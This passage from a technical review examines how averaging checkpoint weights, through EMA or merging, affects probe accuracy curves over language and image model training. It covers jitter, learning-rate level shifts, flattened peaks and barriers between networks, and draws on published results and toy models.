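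The experiments used pairs of fully trained image classifiers on small datasets, not neighbouring checkpoints. In *On the Emergence of Cross-Task Linearity in Pretraining-Finetuning Paradigm*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2024) extended the result to models fine-tuned on different tasks from the same pretrained checkpoint, and found that the lengths of the activations matched too. Their experiments include the text model T5 as well as image models, but fine-tuning usually changes a model much less than pretraining does. Linear connectivity can also fail early in training, so the result may not hold for averages of very early checkpoints.

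Averaging networks from unrelated runs can shrink their activations. In *Do We Really Need Permutations?*, Ito, Yamada and colleagues (2025) averaged pairs of very wide, independently trained image classifiers. In their model, the averaged network's activations keep the direction of the average of the two original networks' activations, but their length halves with each layer after the first, so by layer 5 they would be a sixteenth as long as that average. *REPAIR* (2022) likewise found that activations vary much less in averages of separately trained networks, even after their neurons are matched. Averaging checkpoints from one run should cause far less shrinkage, but any that occurs is another reason to standardise the activations before probing.

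*Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) extends work on separately trained networks to much larger models, which it aligns first, but it mainly measures loss and accuracy. A researcher can check the activations of her own averaged network by running a few hundred sentences through it and the five checkpoints, then comparing its activations with the mean of the checkpoints' activations. She should first subtract each network's mean activation, because a large component shared by all sentences would push every cosine towards 1. The cosine between pairs of individual checkpoints gives a baseline, and the ratio of the averaged network's activation lengths to those of the checkpoint mean shows any shrinkage. A poor match means that the averaged network's activations are not simply a smoother version of the checkpoints' activations, though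 it doesn't make the network invalid.

### Weights, activations, probe outputs and accuracy scores

Averaging can happen at four points between the weights and the final score. The table shows what each requires for a window of five checkpoints.

| Averaged quantity | Networks to run | Probes to train | What the score describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 1 | 1 | One network with less noise |
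| Activations | 5 | 1 | A combination of five networks' activations |
| Probe outputs | 5 | 5 | A joint decision by five probes |
| Accuracy scores | 5 | 5 | A typical raw checkpoint |

Averaging accuracy scores and averaging probe outputs can give very different results. Suppose positive outputs mean past tense, and the probes at three checkpoints give 0.9, −0.3 and 0.6 for *walked*. Two of the three are right, so the average accuracy on this word is 67%, but the average output is 0.4, which is positive and therefore right. If the errors fall on different words at different checkpoints, the averaged outputs could be right on every word while the average accuracy stays at 67%.

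A linear probe only multiplies by fixed weights and adds, so applying one probe to the checkpoints' average activations gives the same output as averaging the probe's outputs across the checkpoints. If the averaged network's activations match that average, probing the averaged network also gives the same output. The equivalence fails when each checkpoint has its own probe, as the procedure above requires.

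Zhou, Chen and colleagues compared averaging weights with averaging outputs, using sets of three image models fine-tuned with different settings. The accuracy of the weight-averaged network rose and fell with the accuracy of the averaged outputs. The comparison used the models' own outputs, not those of probes.

Averaging weights is useful for studying how one model develops because it produces a single network that can process text by itself. The other methods can combine information that no single network contains. For example, if one checkpoint represents regular verbs well and another represents irregular verbs well, their combined outputs might classify both, even if neither checkpoint can. Averaged accuracy scores are still useful for comparison, because they show how much of any improvement comes from averaging the weights and how much comes from smoothing the curve.

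### Evidence from image models

Two older studies of image models show that averaging weights can make features easier to use. *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (Caron, Touvron and colleagues, 2021) introduced DINO, a method for training image networks without labels. A student network learns to match the output of a teacher network when the two are given different crops of the same picture. The teacher has the same architecture, and its weights are an EMA of the student's.

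Caron and colleagues tested the features of the student and teacher networks during training by classifying each image according to its 20 nearest neighbours among labelled images. This method has no probe to train, so it avoids the large variation they saw when they changed a linear classifier's learning rate. The teacher's features gave higher accuracy than the student's throughout training, for both a vision transformer and ResNet-50.

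The teacher had no such advantage when it was instead a copy of the student from the previous epoch. This fits the idea that the benefit comes from averaging, since a single old copy lags behind the student as an average does but doesn't reduce noise. However, Caron and colleagues add that earlier methods with an EMA teacher had not shown the advantage either, so averaging doesn't guarantee better features.

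DINO also differs from language-model pretraining in that its student learns from the teacher, so better teacher features feed back into the student. The learning rate follows a cosine schedule after warmup, while the EMA's coefficient rises from 0.996 to 1. By the lag formula, the average trails the student by about 250 steps at first and 500 halfway through. The noise and the averaging window therefore both change during the run, so the gap between the two curves does not isolate the effect of averaging at a constant learning rate.

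Morales-Brotons and colleagues kept their EMA outside the training loop, so it could not affect the network being averaged. In 2024 they reported how well features transferred from one image dataset to another when they froze the network and trained a new linear classifier, essentially a probe, on its features. After training on Tiny-ImageNet, the ordinary network reached 52.77% on CIFAR-100 and the EMA reached 57.78%. The EMA also did better in the other three transfers they tested.

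A gain of five points is large for a probe, but averaging may not account for all of it, because the two networks also differed in training time. The ordinary network had finished its cosine schedule, while the EMA came from an earlier point in training, chosen on validation data. An even earlier EMA, chosen for the lowest loss instead of the highest accuracy, transferred better in three of the four tests, and Morales-Brotons and colleagues think early stopping is the likely reason.

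### When accuracy has reached its ceiling

Probe accuracy can stop changing early in training, even if the representation keeps changing. Reblitz-Richardson probed OLMo-2 1B every 1,000 steps over its first 36,000 steps. On the easier moral sentences, mean accuracy across the layers was 0.942 at step 4,000 and 0.953 at step 36,000. With scores this high, a small loss of the property might not show up in the accuracy.

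One alternative is the margin, a test example's distance from the probe's boundary, which changed in OpenCoder while accuracy barely moved. Another is what Reblitz-Richardson calls fragility, measured by training a probe on clean activations and then adding random noise to the test activations. The critical noise is the smallest noise level that pushes accuracy below 0.6, and a low value means the representation is fragile.

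Margin and critical noise are closely related for a linear probe. Noise with standard deviation σ in each activation moves an example towards or away from the boundary by a random amount that also has standard deviation σ. An example at distance d on the correct side stays there with probability Φ(d/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If every example were at distance 1, accuracy would be 69% at σ = 2 and would drop to 60% at about σ = 4.

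In OLMo-2, critical noise kept changing long after accuracy had levelled off:

| Step | Mean accuracy | Mean critical noise |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.586 | 0.52 |
| 1,000 | 0.731 | 9.12 |
| 4,000 | 0.942 | 18.31 |
| 10,000 | 0.946 | 18.44 |
| 20,000 | 0.948 | 10.56 |
| 36,000 | 0.953 | 4.69 |

The fall in critical noise after its rise is mostly an artefact of scale. If all activations shrink by half, every margin and the critical noise also halve, although no prediction changes. When Reblitz-Richardson rescaled each layer's activations to the same overall size at every checkpoint, critical noise was 13.8 at step 4,000 and 15.0 at step 36,000. For the harder moral sentences, it fell from 6.6 to 1.8 without rescaling but rose from 4.1 to 5.9 with it.

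Rescaling is safer whenever two networks are compared, including a raw checkpoint and an average. Reblitz-Richardson recommends it for comparisons between layers and considers the original units adequate within one layer, even across checkpoints. But the fall over training largely disappeared after rescaling, which suggests that the size of a layer's activations also changes between checkpoints. Rescaling is also safer for margins. In OLMo-3 7B, critical noise rose from 2.91 to 6.19 over 1.4 million steps, but these values are in the original units, so the rise may partly reflect a change of scale.

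Rescaled fragility can still differ between models with nearly the same accuracy. Reblitz-Richardson fine-tuned copies of one early checkpoint on fables, on repeated statements such as "Stealing is wrong", or on a text by Darwin. Peak accuracy was between 0.740 and 0.750 for all three. After rescaling, critical noise was 1.37 for the copy trained on repeated statements and 1.75 and 1.87 for the other two. The evidence is thin, because the 95% interval for the difference in critical noise between the fables and repeated-statements copies runs from 0.01 to 0.91.

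These last values come from a formula based on the margins, while those in the table come from trying a few fixed noise levels, each about three times the one before. Such wide spacing makes small changes hard to see, so the formula is better for comparing raw and averaged checkpoints, which may differ only slightly.

A harder test can also bring accuracy back into a range where it can rise or fall. On the sentences about motives and circumstances, for example, accuracy levelled off at about 0.77. But that test set had only 40 pairs, and accuracy at the last checkpoint varied by about 0.03 between splits of the data, so detecting a small effect of averaging would take many more sentences.

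## Whether averaging removes a false rise and fall

Noise in the weights can make a probe's score rise and fall, through jitter or a level shift, even though the network has neither gained nor lost the property.

Jitter is the scatter between neighbouring checkpoints. Each checkpoint records the weights at a different point in their random movement, so one may score 0.80 and the next 0.77. If a researcher treats the highest score as the peak, jitter alone will produce a fall after it. Suppose she probes 20 checkpoints whose scores vary independently around the same level, with a standard deviation of 1 point. On average, the highest score will be 1.9 points above that level.

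A level shift is a change in the typical score when the learning rate changes. If developers anneal a model and later resume training at a high rate, the annealed checkpoints may all score higher than those before and after. Probing more checkpoints makes jitter easier to recognise, but it makes a level shift look more like a real rise and fall, because all the checkpoints on each side of the learning rate change have similar scores.

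In a simple model of probe accuracy, averaging the weights reduces both the false rise and the false fall. Published benchmark results support this, but in some cases averaging hid a real change or introduced a new one.

### A model of probe accuracy

Suppose a linear probe gives each verb a number, and the numbers for past-tense and present-tense verbs form two bell curves. Both have standard deviation s, and their centres are Δ apart. If the two tenses are equally common, the best boundary is halfway between the centres. The probe is wrong about a verb that lies more than Δ/2 from its own centre in the direction of the other, so

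accuracy = Φ(Δ / 2s)

where Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution. The spread has two sources:

s² = 1 + kη

The 1 is the natural variation among verbs, and kη is the scatter that noisy weights add. This scatter grows with the learning rate η because the variance of the weights does. The constant k sets how strongly the noise affects this property.

Suppose Δ stays at 2, so the network represents tense equally well throughout. At an annealed checkpoint, η is close to zero, s is 1, and the accuracy is Φ(1), or 0.84. If the developers then raise the learning rate until kη = 3, s becomes 2 and the accuracy drops to Φ(0.5), or 0.69. If the rate was equally high before annealing, the accuracy rises from 0.69 to 0.84 and falls back to 0.69, even though the property hasn't changed.

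Averaging hardly changes the annealed reading but raises the other two. An EMA that leaves 9% of the noise variance reduces kη from 3 to 0.27, and the three readings become 0.81, 0.84 and 0.81. The table shows results for other amounts of remaining noise.

| Noise variance left | Accuracy at the high learning rate | Share of the false fall removed |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (raw checkpoint) | 0.69 | 0% |
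| 98% | 0.69 | 1% |
| 36% | 0.76 | 43% |
| 20% | 0.79 | 63% |
| 9% | 0.81 | 81% |

Averaging always removes a smaller share of the fall than of the noise, because the first bit of noise lowers accuracy the most. An equal average of five checkpoints leaves at least 20% of the variance, so in this example it would still show a false fall of almost 6 points. If the noise that lowers accuracy lies in the flattest directions, where averaging leaves about 98% of it, the fall would hardly shrink.

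The model also produces jitter. If the scatter happens to be 2.5 at one checkpoint and 3.5 at the next, the accuracies are 0.70 and 0.68. Reducing the scatter at both checkpoints to 9% of its original value brings the accuracies within 0.01 of each other.

A false fall is largest for properties that the probe recovers moderately well. The same noise lowers accuracy from 99.9% to 93% when Δ = 6, and from 60% to 55% when Δ = 0.5. All these numbers depend on the invented value kη = 3, and the noise in a real network could be much weaker.

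### Noise that a retrained probe can absorb

The model assumes that weight noise moves the activations for different sentences by different amounts, in ways unrelated to the property. If the noise added 0.5 to the same activation for every sentence, a new probe would move its boundary by 0.5 and be just as accurate.

A new probe can undo more complicated changes too. Suppose the last step before the probe multiplies an input x by a square matrix W, and noise changes this matrix to W + E. If a probe with coefficients a worked on the original activations, then the coefficients

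a′ᵀ = aᵀW(W + E)⁻¹

give exactly the same outputs on the new ones, provided W + E has an inverse. Noise in that matrix therefore costs a linear probe nothing in principle, though a penalty on large coefficients can stop it from reaching this solution.

Noise does more damage when it passes through an operation that discards information, such as ReLU. If noise pushes a unit's input below zero for some past-tense verbs, the unit outputs zero for all of them, and no later coefficient can recover their differences from that unit. The probe may still recover the information from other units, since a layer often encodes the same distinction in several of its thousands of activations.

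The model therefore describes a bad case. If most of the noise only rotates or shifts the activations, readings from raw checkpoints are already comparable, and averaging has little to correct.

### Averaging the scores instead

Averaging the scores of neighbouring checkpoints reduces jitter but does not remove a level shift. In the example above, the mean of 0.70 and 0.68 is 0.69, which is 15 points below the annealed score, and including more noisy checkpoints would not raise the mean to 0.84.

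Averaging the weights can remove a false rise and fall because accuracy curves downwards around a good solution. Suppose a single weight x determines the accuracy, which is 0.84 − 0.15x², and two checkpoints have x = −1 and x = 1. Both have an accuracy of 0.69, so their mean accuracy is also 0.69, but their average weight is 0, which gives an accuracy of 0.84.

Nishida, Isonuma and Oda (2025) leave this curvature out of their argument for averaging in *Instability in Downstream Task Performance During LLM Pretraining*. They assume that neighbouring checkpoints are so close that the score changes linearly between them. The averaged network's score is then the mean of the checkpoints' scores, and a sequence of such means can't vary more from step to step than the original scores. This explains why averaging reduces jitter. But if the score were exactly linear, averaging the weights would give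 the same result as averaging the scores, and neither would correct a level shift.

Measured scores suggest that the curvature matters. In *MaP*, a merge of five checkpoints scored higher than the mean of their five scores, and sometimes higher than the best of them. *MaP* presents this as an advantage over score averaging, which it criticises for lagging when a model is improving quickly. But an equal average of weights has the same lag as an equal average of scores over the same window, so the merged model's higher score is better evidence that merging removed noise than that it was more up to date.

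In *Nemotron 3 Super*, the raw checkpoints caught up with the merged ones during the learning-rate decay. Part of their rise was probably a level shift of this kind, although the training data changed at the same time.

### How large the jitter is

Nishida and colleagues measured jitter in seven language models with 150 million to 13 billion parameters, trained on 2.1 trillion tokens of Japanese, English and code. For most of training, the developers saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. Scores rose over the long run but went up and down between checkpoints in every task category except translation, even late in training. Answers to many individual questions switched repeatedly between right and wrong. Larger models were not consistently steadier.

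Over the last fifth of the 13-billion-parameter model's checkpoints, the overall score averaged 0.477 with a standard deviation of 0.006. In single task categories, the standard deviation ranged from 0.005 to 0.029. If a category's standard deviation is 0.02 and its scores are independent, the highest of 20 checkpoints would be almost 0.04 above the typical one, so a fall of that size from a peak could easily be due to chance.

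They tried averaging the weights of 2, 3, 5, 10 or 20 checkpoints, and longer windows generally helped more. With one of the longer windows, the mean overall score rose to 0.483 and the standard deviation fell to 0.004. For tasks with a fixed set of answers, they also ran each checkpoint separately and took a majority vote. Voting did more to steady the answers to individual questions, while weight averaging raised the mean score more.

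Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026) show in *Synthetic Pre-Pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* that a single checkpoint can be misleading. They tested whether a short warm-up on artificial sequences, such as nested brackets, improves a language model's later training. For each of 12 combinations of model size and training text, they trained one model with the bracket warm-up and one without, each for 10,000 steps. Every 1,000 steps, they compared the two on BLiMP, which tests whether a model gives a grammatical sentence a higher probability than an ungrammatical one.

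In one combination, the model with the warm-up scored 2.93 points higher at the final checkpoint. Over the last six checkpoints, it averaged 0.28 points lower, and the warm-up helped at only two of the six. The difference at the final checkpoint and the mean difference over six checkpoints had opposite signs in half of the 12 combinations. On the average of ten other benchmarks, they never had opposite signs.

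Jitter may not be the only cause of these disagreements. The learning rate fell over the last 1,000 steps, so only the final checkpoint was cooled down. Both models followed the same schedule, so any shift common to both cancels in the difference, but one model could have gained more from the cooldown than the other. In the example, the mean difference over the five earlier checkpoints is about −0.9 points. When Yamaguchi and colleagues left out the final checkpoint, their overall conclusions held.

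Jitter also depended on the kind of grammar tested. Across checkpoints, the effect of the warm-up had an average standard deviation of 5.7 points on the semantic parts of BLiMP, 1.5 on word forms and 0.9 on syntax. If probes behave similarly, an averaging window that gives steady readings for one property may be far too short for another.

These results come from averaging scores within a run, which cannot remove differences between runs. Yamaguchi and colleagues repeated one combination with three random seeds. On sentences with quantifiers, such as *every* or *at least*, the six-checkpoint means were −8.7, +3.9 and −0.3 points. Even the direction of the effect differed between seeds, although each mean covered half of a training run.

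### Why a smoother curve may be less accurate

*MaP* measures how steady a series of scores is with Kendall's rank correlation, τ. For n checkpoints there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs. If the later checkpoint scores higher in P of them,

τ = 4P / (n(n − 1)) − 1

A τ of 1 means that the later checkpoint scored higher in every pair, and 0 means that it scored higher in half of them. Merging four checkpoints increased τ on 13 of 14 benchmarks. On RACE, a reading test, τ rose from 0.237 to 0.745, so the later checkpoint scored higher in 87% of pairs instead of 62%. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, τ fell slightly, from 0.248 to 0.200.

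Merging more checkpoints did not always increase τ further. With 12 checkpoints, τ on MMLU reached 0.389, but on RACE it fell back to 0.479, and on three of the four programming tests it was lower than for raw checkpoints. Some of these differences are probably chance. *MaP* gives confidence intervals only for a smaller model, where τ on one programming test was 0.133 with a 95% interval from −0.314 to 0.568. If the intervals for MMLU are anywhere near as wide, the small decrease there means very little.

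A more serious problem for studying rises and falls is that any fall lowers τ, even a real one. Suppose decodability at five points in training is really 0.60, 0.70, 0.80, 0.75 and 0.70. The later value is higher in 6 of the 10 pairs, so τ is 0.2. A method that distorted these values to 0.60, 0.70, 0.75, 0.76 and 0.77 would have a perfect τ of 1, despite erasing a real fall. The increase in τ on RACE is therefore good evidence that merging removed jitter only if the model's reading ability was improving throughout, as is likely during pretraining.

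Overlapping windows also smooth a curve more than they improve its accuracy. If each average covers 20 checkpoints and moves forward by one, consecutive averages share 19 of them. For purely random scores, this averaging cuts the typical change between consecutive readings by a factor of 20, but the typical error of each reading by only about 4.5. Nishida and colleagues' main measure of instability is the average change between consecutive readings, so it partly reflects this overlap.

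The overlap between successive averages can turn jitter into a convincing rise and fall. Suppose one checkpoint scores 5 points too high. In the raw series, it appears as a single spike. A moving average of five scores raises five consecutive readings by 1 point each, which looks like a small, sustained rise and fall. Averaging the weights would do much the same if the score changes roughly linearly between the checkpoints.

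*MaP*'s independence assumption has a similar effect. *MaP* treats the noise in checkpoints 12.5 billion tokens apart as practically independent, in which case merging four would leave a quarter of the variance. But at 16 million tokens per step, the checkpoints are only about 780 steps apart. In a direction where the correlation between weights at different steps takes about 1,000 steps to decay, merging four would leave nearly half the variance.

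A comparison with a known answer is better evidence than smoothness. *MaP* makes such a comparison with three models, whose training texts emphasised mathematics, code and general knowledge respectively. Their raw scores crossed repeatedly, so the best model depended on the checkpoint. After merging, each model was consistently the best on the subject its training text emphasised, as expected. This shows that merging can reveal a true difference between models, but not that it preserves the shape of one model's curve over time.

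Averaging can also change the result of a comparison without making clear which result is right. *Weight Averaging at Small Budgets Confounds Formula-Labeled Pretraining in Microstructure-Property Regression* (2026) tested a pretraining method on networks that predict a material's physical properties from images. Its main comparisons used an EMA. Repeating three of them without the EMA, with 100 labelled examples, reversed one conclusion and left the other two unchanged.

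### Real changes that averaging hides or reveals

Averaging can remove a fall that really happened. In *Post-Hoc Reversal*, Ranjan, Garg and colleagues (2024) trained image classifiers on a dataset with about 40% wrong labels. At each epoch (one pass through the data), they evaluated both the raw network and the average of all the checkpoints so far. Between epochs 5 and 50, the raw network made more and more errors on test images while the averaged network made fewer.

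Ranjan and colleagues attribute the raw network's decline to its memorising the wrong labels. Its predictions for mislabelled training images changed from one epoch to the next about twice as often as those for correctly labelled ones, so averaging cancelled more of what it had learned from the wrong labels than from the correct ones. Only the raw network got worse at classifying new images, so anyone who treated the averaged curve as a cleaner record of that network would wrongly conclude that the decline was an artefact.

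Another result in the same work fits a level shift. On satellite images, Ranjan and colleagues compared a constant learning rate with two decaying ones. The constant rate gave the worst raw networks but the best results after averaging and similar corrections. Anyone who planned to average would therefore have ranked the schedules wrongly by comparing raw checkpoints. On another dataset, Reddit-12k, averaging the weights and combining several runs produced a model whose error fell, rose and fell again during training, although the raw networks showed no such pattern.

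A change in learning rate can also alter what a network learns, and averaging does not undo that. Morales-Brotons and colleagues used a cosine schedule to train an image classifier on data in which about 40% of the labels were wrong. The EMA's accuracy on correctly labelled test images peaked at 65.15% at epoch 100 of 200, then fell to 55.5% by the end. They reran the second half with the learning rate held constant and concluded that the decay, rather than longer training alone, had caused the fall. The lower learning rate allowed the network to fit the wrong labels.

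This rise and fall comes from the schedule and survives averaging. It doesn't fit the accuracy model above, where a lower learning rate can only reduce noise and improve the score. Morales-Brotons and colleagues saw a milder version with correct labels. The EMA peaked at about epoch 150 and then declined slightly until it matched the raw network, which was usually at its best at the end. The averaged series therefore showed a fall that the raw series did not.

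These networks saw the same images up to 200 times, which gave them many chances to memorise mistakes. A language model that sees most of its text only once has fewer chances, so the effect may be much weaker in pretraining. The effect is more relevant to fine-tuning, where developers often repeat a small dataset.

Neither a level shift nor this kind of memorisation can so easily explain a large, lasting fall at a constant learning rate. *DINOv3* (2025) describes such a fall in an image network with about 7 billion parameters, trained without labels and, after warmup, at a constant learning rate. The developers trained one linear classifier to name the object in an image and another to label each small patch of it. Accuracy at naming objects improved throughout training, but the patch classifier got worse after about 200,000 steps and eventually fell below its early level.

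Jitter is an unlikely cause, because the decline continued over hundreds of thousands of steps. *DINOv3* also reports a change in the activations that would explain the decline. Each patch's activations had become more similar to the network's summary of the whole image, so they carried less information about their own location. If averaging had removed this decline, that would have been a reason to distrust the averaging.

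### The missing test with probes

No published study appears to have trained new probes on averaged checkpoints from across a run and compared them with probes on cooled-down checkpoints from the same points. It is therefore unknown how much of a false fall in decodability averaging removes in practice. In the accuracy model, averaging removes between almost none and about four-fifths of the fall, depending on which directions the harmful noise lies in.

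Benchmark results can't answer the question, because a model's answers and a probe's accuracy can change differently. In their reinforcement-learning analysis, Ravulapalli and Chadha found no clear trend in retrained probes, although the model's accuracy at recalling information from its prompt fell from 0.590 to 0.510 over 2,400 steps. In another model, OLMo-2-7B, both recall and probe accuracy improved after the first stage of fine-tuning. Recall failures fell from 194 to 58 in 400 attempts, and probe accuracy rose from 0.787 to 0.953.

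Averages may also not always be good enough for following a network through training. *Why Do We Need Weight Decay in Modern Deep Learning?* (2023) compared an EMA with lowering the learning rate as ways of removing noise from an image classifier. The EMA gave slightly better performance and needed no extra training. But the paper found that the EMA described only where training eventually settles and could not adequately capture how the network developed along the way. To study that development, the paper instead lowered the learning rate from intermediate points, which is the same idea as a cooldown branch.

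Cooldown branches are also an imperfect standard. According to the same paper, the extra training introduces its own complications, which caused some of the paper's results to depart from its theory. If a probe gave different readings on an averaged and a cooled-down checkpoint, the averaged network might still contain noise, or the cooled-down one might have learned something new during the branch.

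## What averaging itself distorts

An averaged checkpoint mixes weights from different moments in training, so it can blur a real change as well as remove noise. It sometimes performs worse than every checkpoint in the average. Most of these distortions show up in the shape of the probe's curve or in how the averaged network differs from the raw checkpoints.

### Lower, wider and later peaks

Suppose a network gradually comes to encode a property and then loses it. The strength of the feature follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 checkpoint intervals, so almost the whole rise and fall fits into 8 intervals. Suppose too that a feature's strength in the averaged network is the mean of its strengths in the checkpoints, which is a reasonable approximation for close neighbours. For a bell curve with standard deviation σ and an average over the last w intervals of training, the share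 of the peak's height that remains is

(σ√(2π) / w) × (2Φ(w / 2σ) − 1)

With σ = 2 and w = 8, the averaged curve keeps 60% of the real peak's height. It peaks 4 intervals late, when the window is centred on the real peak. Eight saved checkpoints span only 7 intervals, so their average peaks 3.5 intervals late, and it also keeps 60% of the height.

The table gives the share of the height that remains for equal averages of saved checkpoints.

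| Standard deviation of the real peak, in intervals | 5 checkpoints | 8 checkpoints | 20 checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 31% | 13% |
| 2 | 80% | 60% | 25% |
| 4 | 94% | 86% | 50% |
| 8 | 98% | 96% | 79% |

Plotting each reading at the middle of its window corrects the delay but not the peak's height. Averaging K checkpoints also widens the peak, adding (K² − 1)/12 to the variance of the bell curve. With eight checkpoints, the standard deviation grows from 2 intervals to about 3.

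Flattening is harder to see in a probe's accuracy than in the strength of the feature. The previous section modeled accuracy as Φ(Δ/2s), where Δ is the distance between the two classes and s is the spread within each. If s is 1 and Δ peaks at 4, the raw accuracy peaks at 98%. Averaging eight checkpoints reduces the peak in Δ to 2.4 and the peak accuracy to 88%. Δ therefore peaks 40% lower, but the rise in accuracy above the 50% expected by chance is only about a fifth smaller.

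Averaging flattens a peak in Δ, but it also removes noise, which can keep the accuracy peak at nearly the same height. If Δ peaks at 2 and noise in the weights raises s to 2, accuracy peaks at 69% without averaging. Averaging eight checkpoints with independent noise lowers the peak Δ to 1.2 and s to 1.17, so accuracy peaks at 70%. Someone comparing only the heights would wrongly conclude that averaging had preserved the peak, so the width is a better guide.

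While a model is still improving, a long window can reduce the gain from averaging. *Checkpoint Merging via Bayesian Optimization in LLM Pretraining* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) merges checkpoints of Baichuan2, a Chinese language model, that were saved 220 billion tokens apart. On C-Eval, a set of more than 10,000 multiple-choice questions, the checkpoint at 1,540 billion tokens scored 50.92%. Merging it with the previous checkpoint raised the score to 53.06%, but merging three checkpoints gave only 51.76% and merging four gave 51.01%. A window of four reaches back 660 billion tokens, which means that much of the average comes from less trained networks.

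### Abrupt changes that look gradual

If a feature appears suddenly between two saved checkpoints, averaging the last eight checkpoints makes it look as though the model learned it steadily over the whole window. At the first checkpoint with the feature, only one of the eight networks has it, so the average has it at an eighth of its strength. The feature reaches half strength at the fourth checkpoint and full strength at the eighth.

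Many features depend on several weights, which makes the timing of their changes in the averaged model less regular. Suppose one weight detects a pattern and another passes it on, so the feature's strength is the product of the two. Both weights jump from 0 to 1. When m of the eight averaged checkpoints come after the jump, both averaged weights are m/8 and the feature's strength is (m/8)². It doesn't pass half strength until the sixth checkpoint after the jump. If both weights later drop back to 0, the strength falls to 39% by the third checkpoint after the drop.

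In this example, a feature that appears and then disappears seems to last for less time than it did. If it is present at only four consecutive checkpoints, it never exceeds a quarter of its full strength in the averaged network, whereas it would reach half if features averaged linearly.

Liu and colleagues combined Baichuan2's checkpoints at 1,540 and 1,760 billion tokens in 100 different proportions. The later checkpoint did much better on C-Eval, and accuracy tended to rise with its share of the mixture. Only 13% of the mixtures beat it. For the checkpoints at 2,200 and 2,420 billion tokens, which had similar scores, 76% of the mixtures beat the better checkpoint. Averaging thus usually improved on both checkpoints when they were about equally good, but mostly produced a score between theirs when one was much better.

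### When the average is worse than its members

Two networks can compute the same function even though averaging their weights gives a network that computes a different one. For example, a network that multiplies its input by u and then by v returns the input unchanged both when u = v = 1 and when u = v = −1. Averaging those weights gives u = v = 0, and the resulting network returns zero for every input. Researchers call the rise in loss or error along the straight line between two networks' weights a barrier, and linearly connected networks have no barrier between them.

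Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, measured when barriers disappear in image classifiers. They trained a network for some number of steps, copied it, and trained both copies to the end with different data orders and random changes to the images. They then measured the error at 30 points along the line between the finished copies' weights. When they copied the network before any training, the error along the line rose to the level of random guessing in all but the smallest network. When they copied it later, the barrier was smaller, and it eventually vanished. It vanished when they made the copies 3% of the way through training for ResNet-20, a small classifier, and 20% of the way through for the larger ResNet-50.

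Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022), in *Git Re-Basin*, studied networks from separate runs. They reordered one network's neurons to match the other's before averaging, because such networks may have similar neurons in a different order. This removed the barrier between some fully trained networks, but early in training they found no linear connection even after reordering. They also cite work that connected networks at initialisation using an order found at the end of training, so part of the problem may have been finding the right order.

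Both studies concern separate runs or branches, which had much longer to drift apart than neighbouring checkpoints of one run. *Revisiting "Qualitatively Characterizing Neural Network Optimization Problems"* (Frankle, 2020) is closer to checkpoint averaging because it interpolates between points in a run and that run's final weights. For ResNet-20, a barrier appeared at about step 16 of 62,560 and was gone after step 2,000. For ResNet-50, it appeared at about step 256 of 112,590 and lasted until about step 50,000, or 44% of the run. Barriers can therefore arise within a single run, but a line that ends at the final weights spans far more training than any sensible averaging window.

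The optimiser may matter too. Altıntaş, Bachmann and colleagues trained pairs of small networks from the same starting weights with different data orders in *Disentangling Linear Mode Connectivity* (2023). At high learning rates, the barrier in test error was 2.86 percentage points with Adam, the type of optimiser used to train most language models, and 0.05 with stochastic gradient descent. Adding a warmup cut Adam's barrier to 0.23. Language models are normally trained with a warmup too, so it's unclear from these results how large their barriers would be.

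Liu and colleagues merged every pair of 11 successive checkpoints of the language model Baichuan2, 55 pairs in all. On C-Eval, merging neighbours generally helped, except for the two earliest pairs (220 with 440 billion tokens, and 440 with 660 billion). Merging distant checkpoints could give a much lower score than the later checkpoint alone. The checkpoint at 220 billion tokens scored 23.89% and the one at 2,200 billion scored 54.98%, but their merge scored 25.26%, well below the 39.4% mean of the two scores. The merge lost almost all of the later checkpoint's gain on C-Eval over the earlier one.

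Averaging neighbouring checkpoints from late in training also lowered some scores. An equal average of the checkpoints at 1,980 and 2,200 billion tokens scored 53.00% on C-Eval, below either checkpoint alone (55.63% and 54.98%). It also scored below both on another Chinese knowledge test, but above both on an English one and on grade-school mathematics. The C-Eval result is not fully consistent with an earlier experiment in the same paper, in which a merge of the same pair scored 56.65%. These results are still a reason to check each average, especially when its checkpoints are 220 billion tokens apart.

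The weights can also leave a straight path locally, long after the early phase. For Pythia-1B, *Learning to Read Out* (2026) took the matrix that converts the last layer's activations into a score for each possible next token, and estimated it at one checkpoint by interpolating between checkpoints before and after. At step 113,000 of a 143,000-step run, close to an anomaly near step 116,000, the estimate explained only 36% of the variance in the real matrix. An average there would be a poor description of the network at that step, though this result does not show that its loss would be high.

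One reason for such failures is that the loss doesn't curve upwards in every direction. *Does LLM Pre-training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?* (Cai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports directions with negative curvature throughout pretraining, in language models with up to 787 million parameters. If the loss along such a direction is −½x², checkpoints at x = −1 and x = 1 both have a loss of −0.5, but their average has a loss of 0. The negative curvature was much weaker than the strongest positive curvature, which may be why averaging still usually lowers the total loss.

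If the averaged network has a higher loss than the checkpoints in it, there is probably a barrier between them. The loss check described earlier would detect a large barrier, but it could miss a small one if removing noise lowers the loss more than the barrier raises it. A normal loss therefore doesn't guarantee that every feature survived averaging.

### Activations that shrink with depth

Averaging unrelated weights makes them smaller, because positive and negative values partly cancel. If two weight matrices have the same norm and a cosine similarity of ρ, the norm of their average is √((1 + ρ)/2) times as large. For unrelated matrices, ρ is about 0 and the average has 71% of the original norm. In a network that only multiplies by one matrix after another, averaging eight such layers would shrink the final activations to about a sixteenth of their original size.

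Qu and Horvath (2024), in *Vanishing Feature*, observed this problem in pairs of networks with different starting weights. They split each activation into a part that depends on the input, f(x) − f(0), and a fixed offset, f(0), which is the activation for an input of zeros. In averages of eight-layer linear networks trained on handwritten digits, the input-dependent part shrank towards zero from layer to layer. The offset grew and dominated the last layers, so the network gave nearly the same output for every image. Qu and Horvath traced this loss of variation, which earlier work had called variance collapse, to the vanishing of the input-dependent part.

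The same pattern appeared in ordinary image classifiers. Residual connections, which transformers also have, add a layer's input to its output. They made merging work better because they give the signal a path around the shrunken weights.

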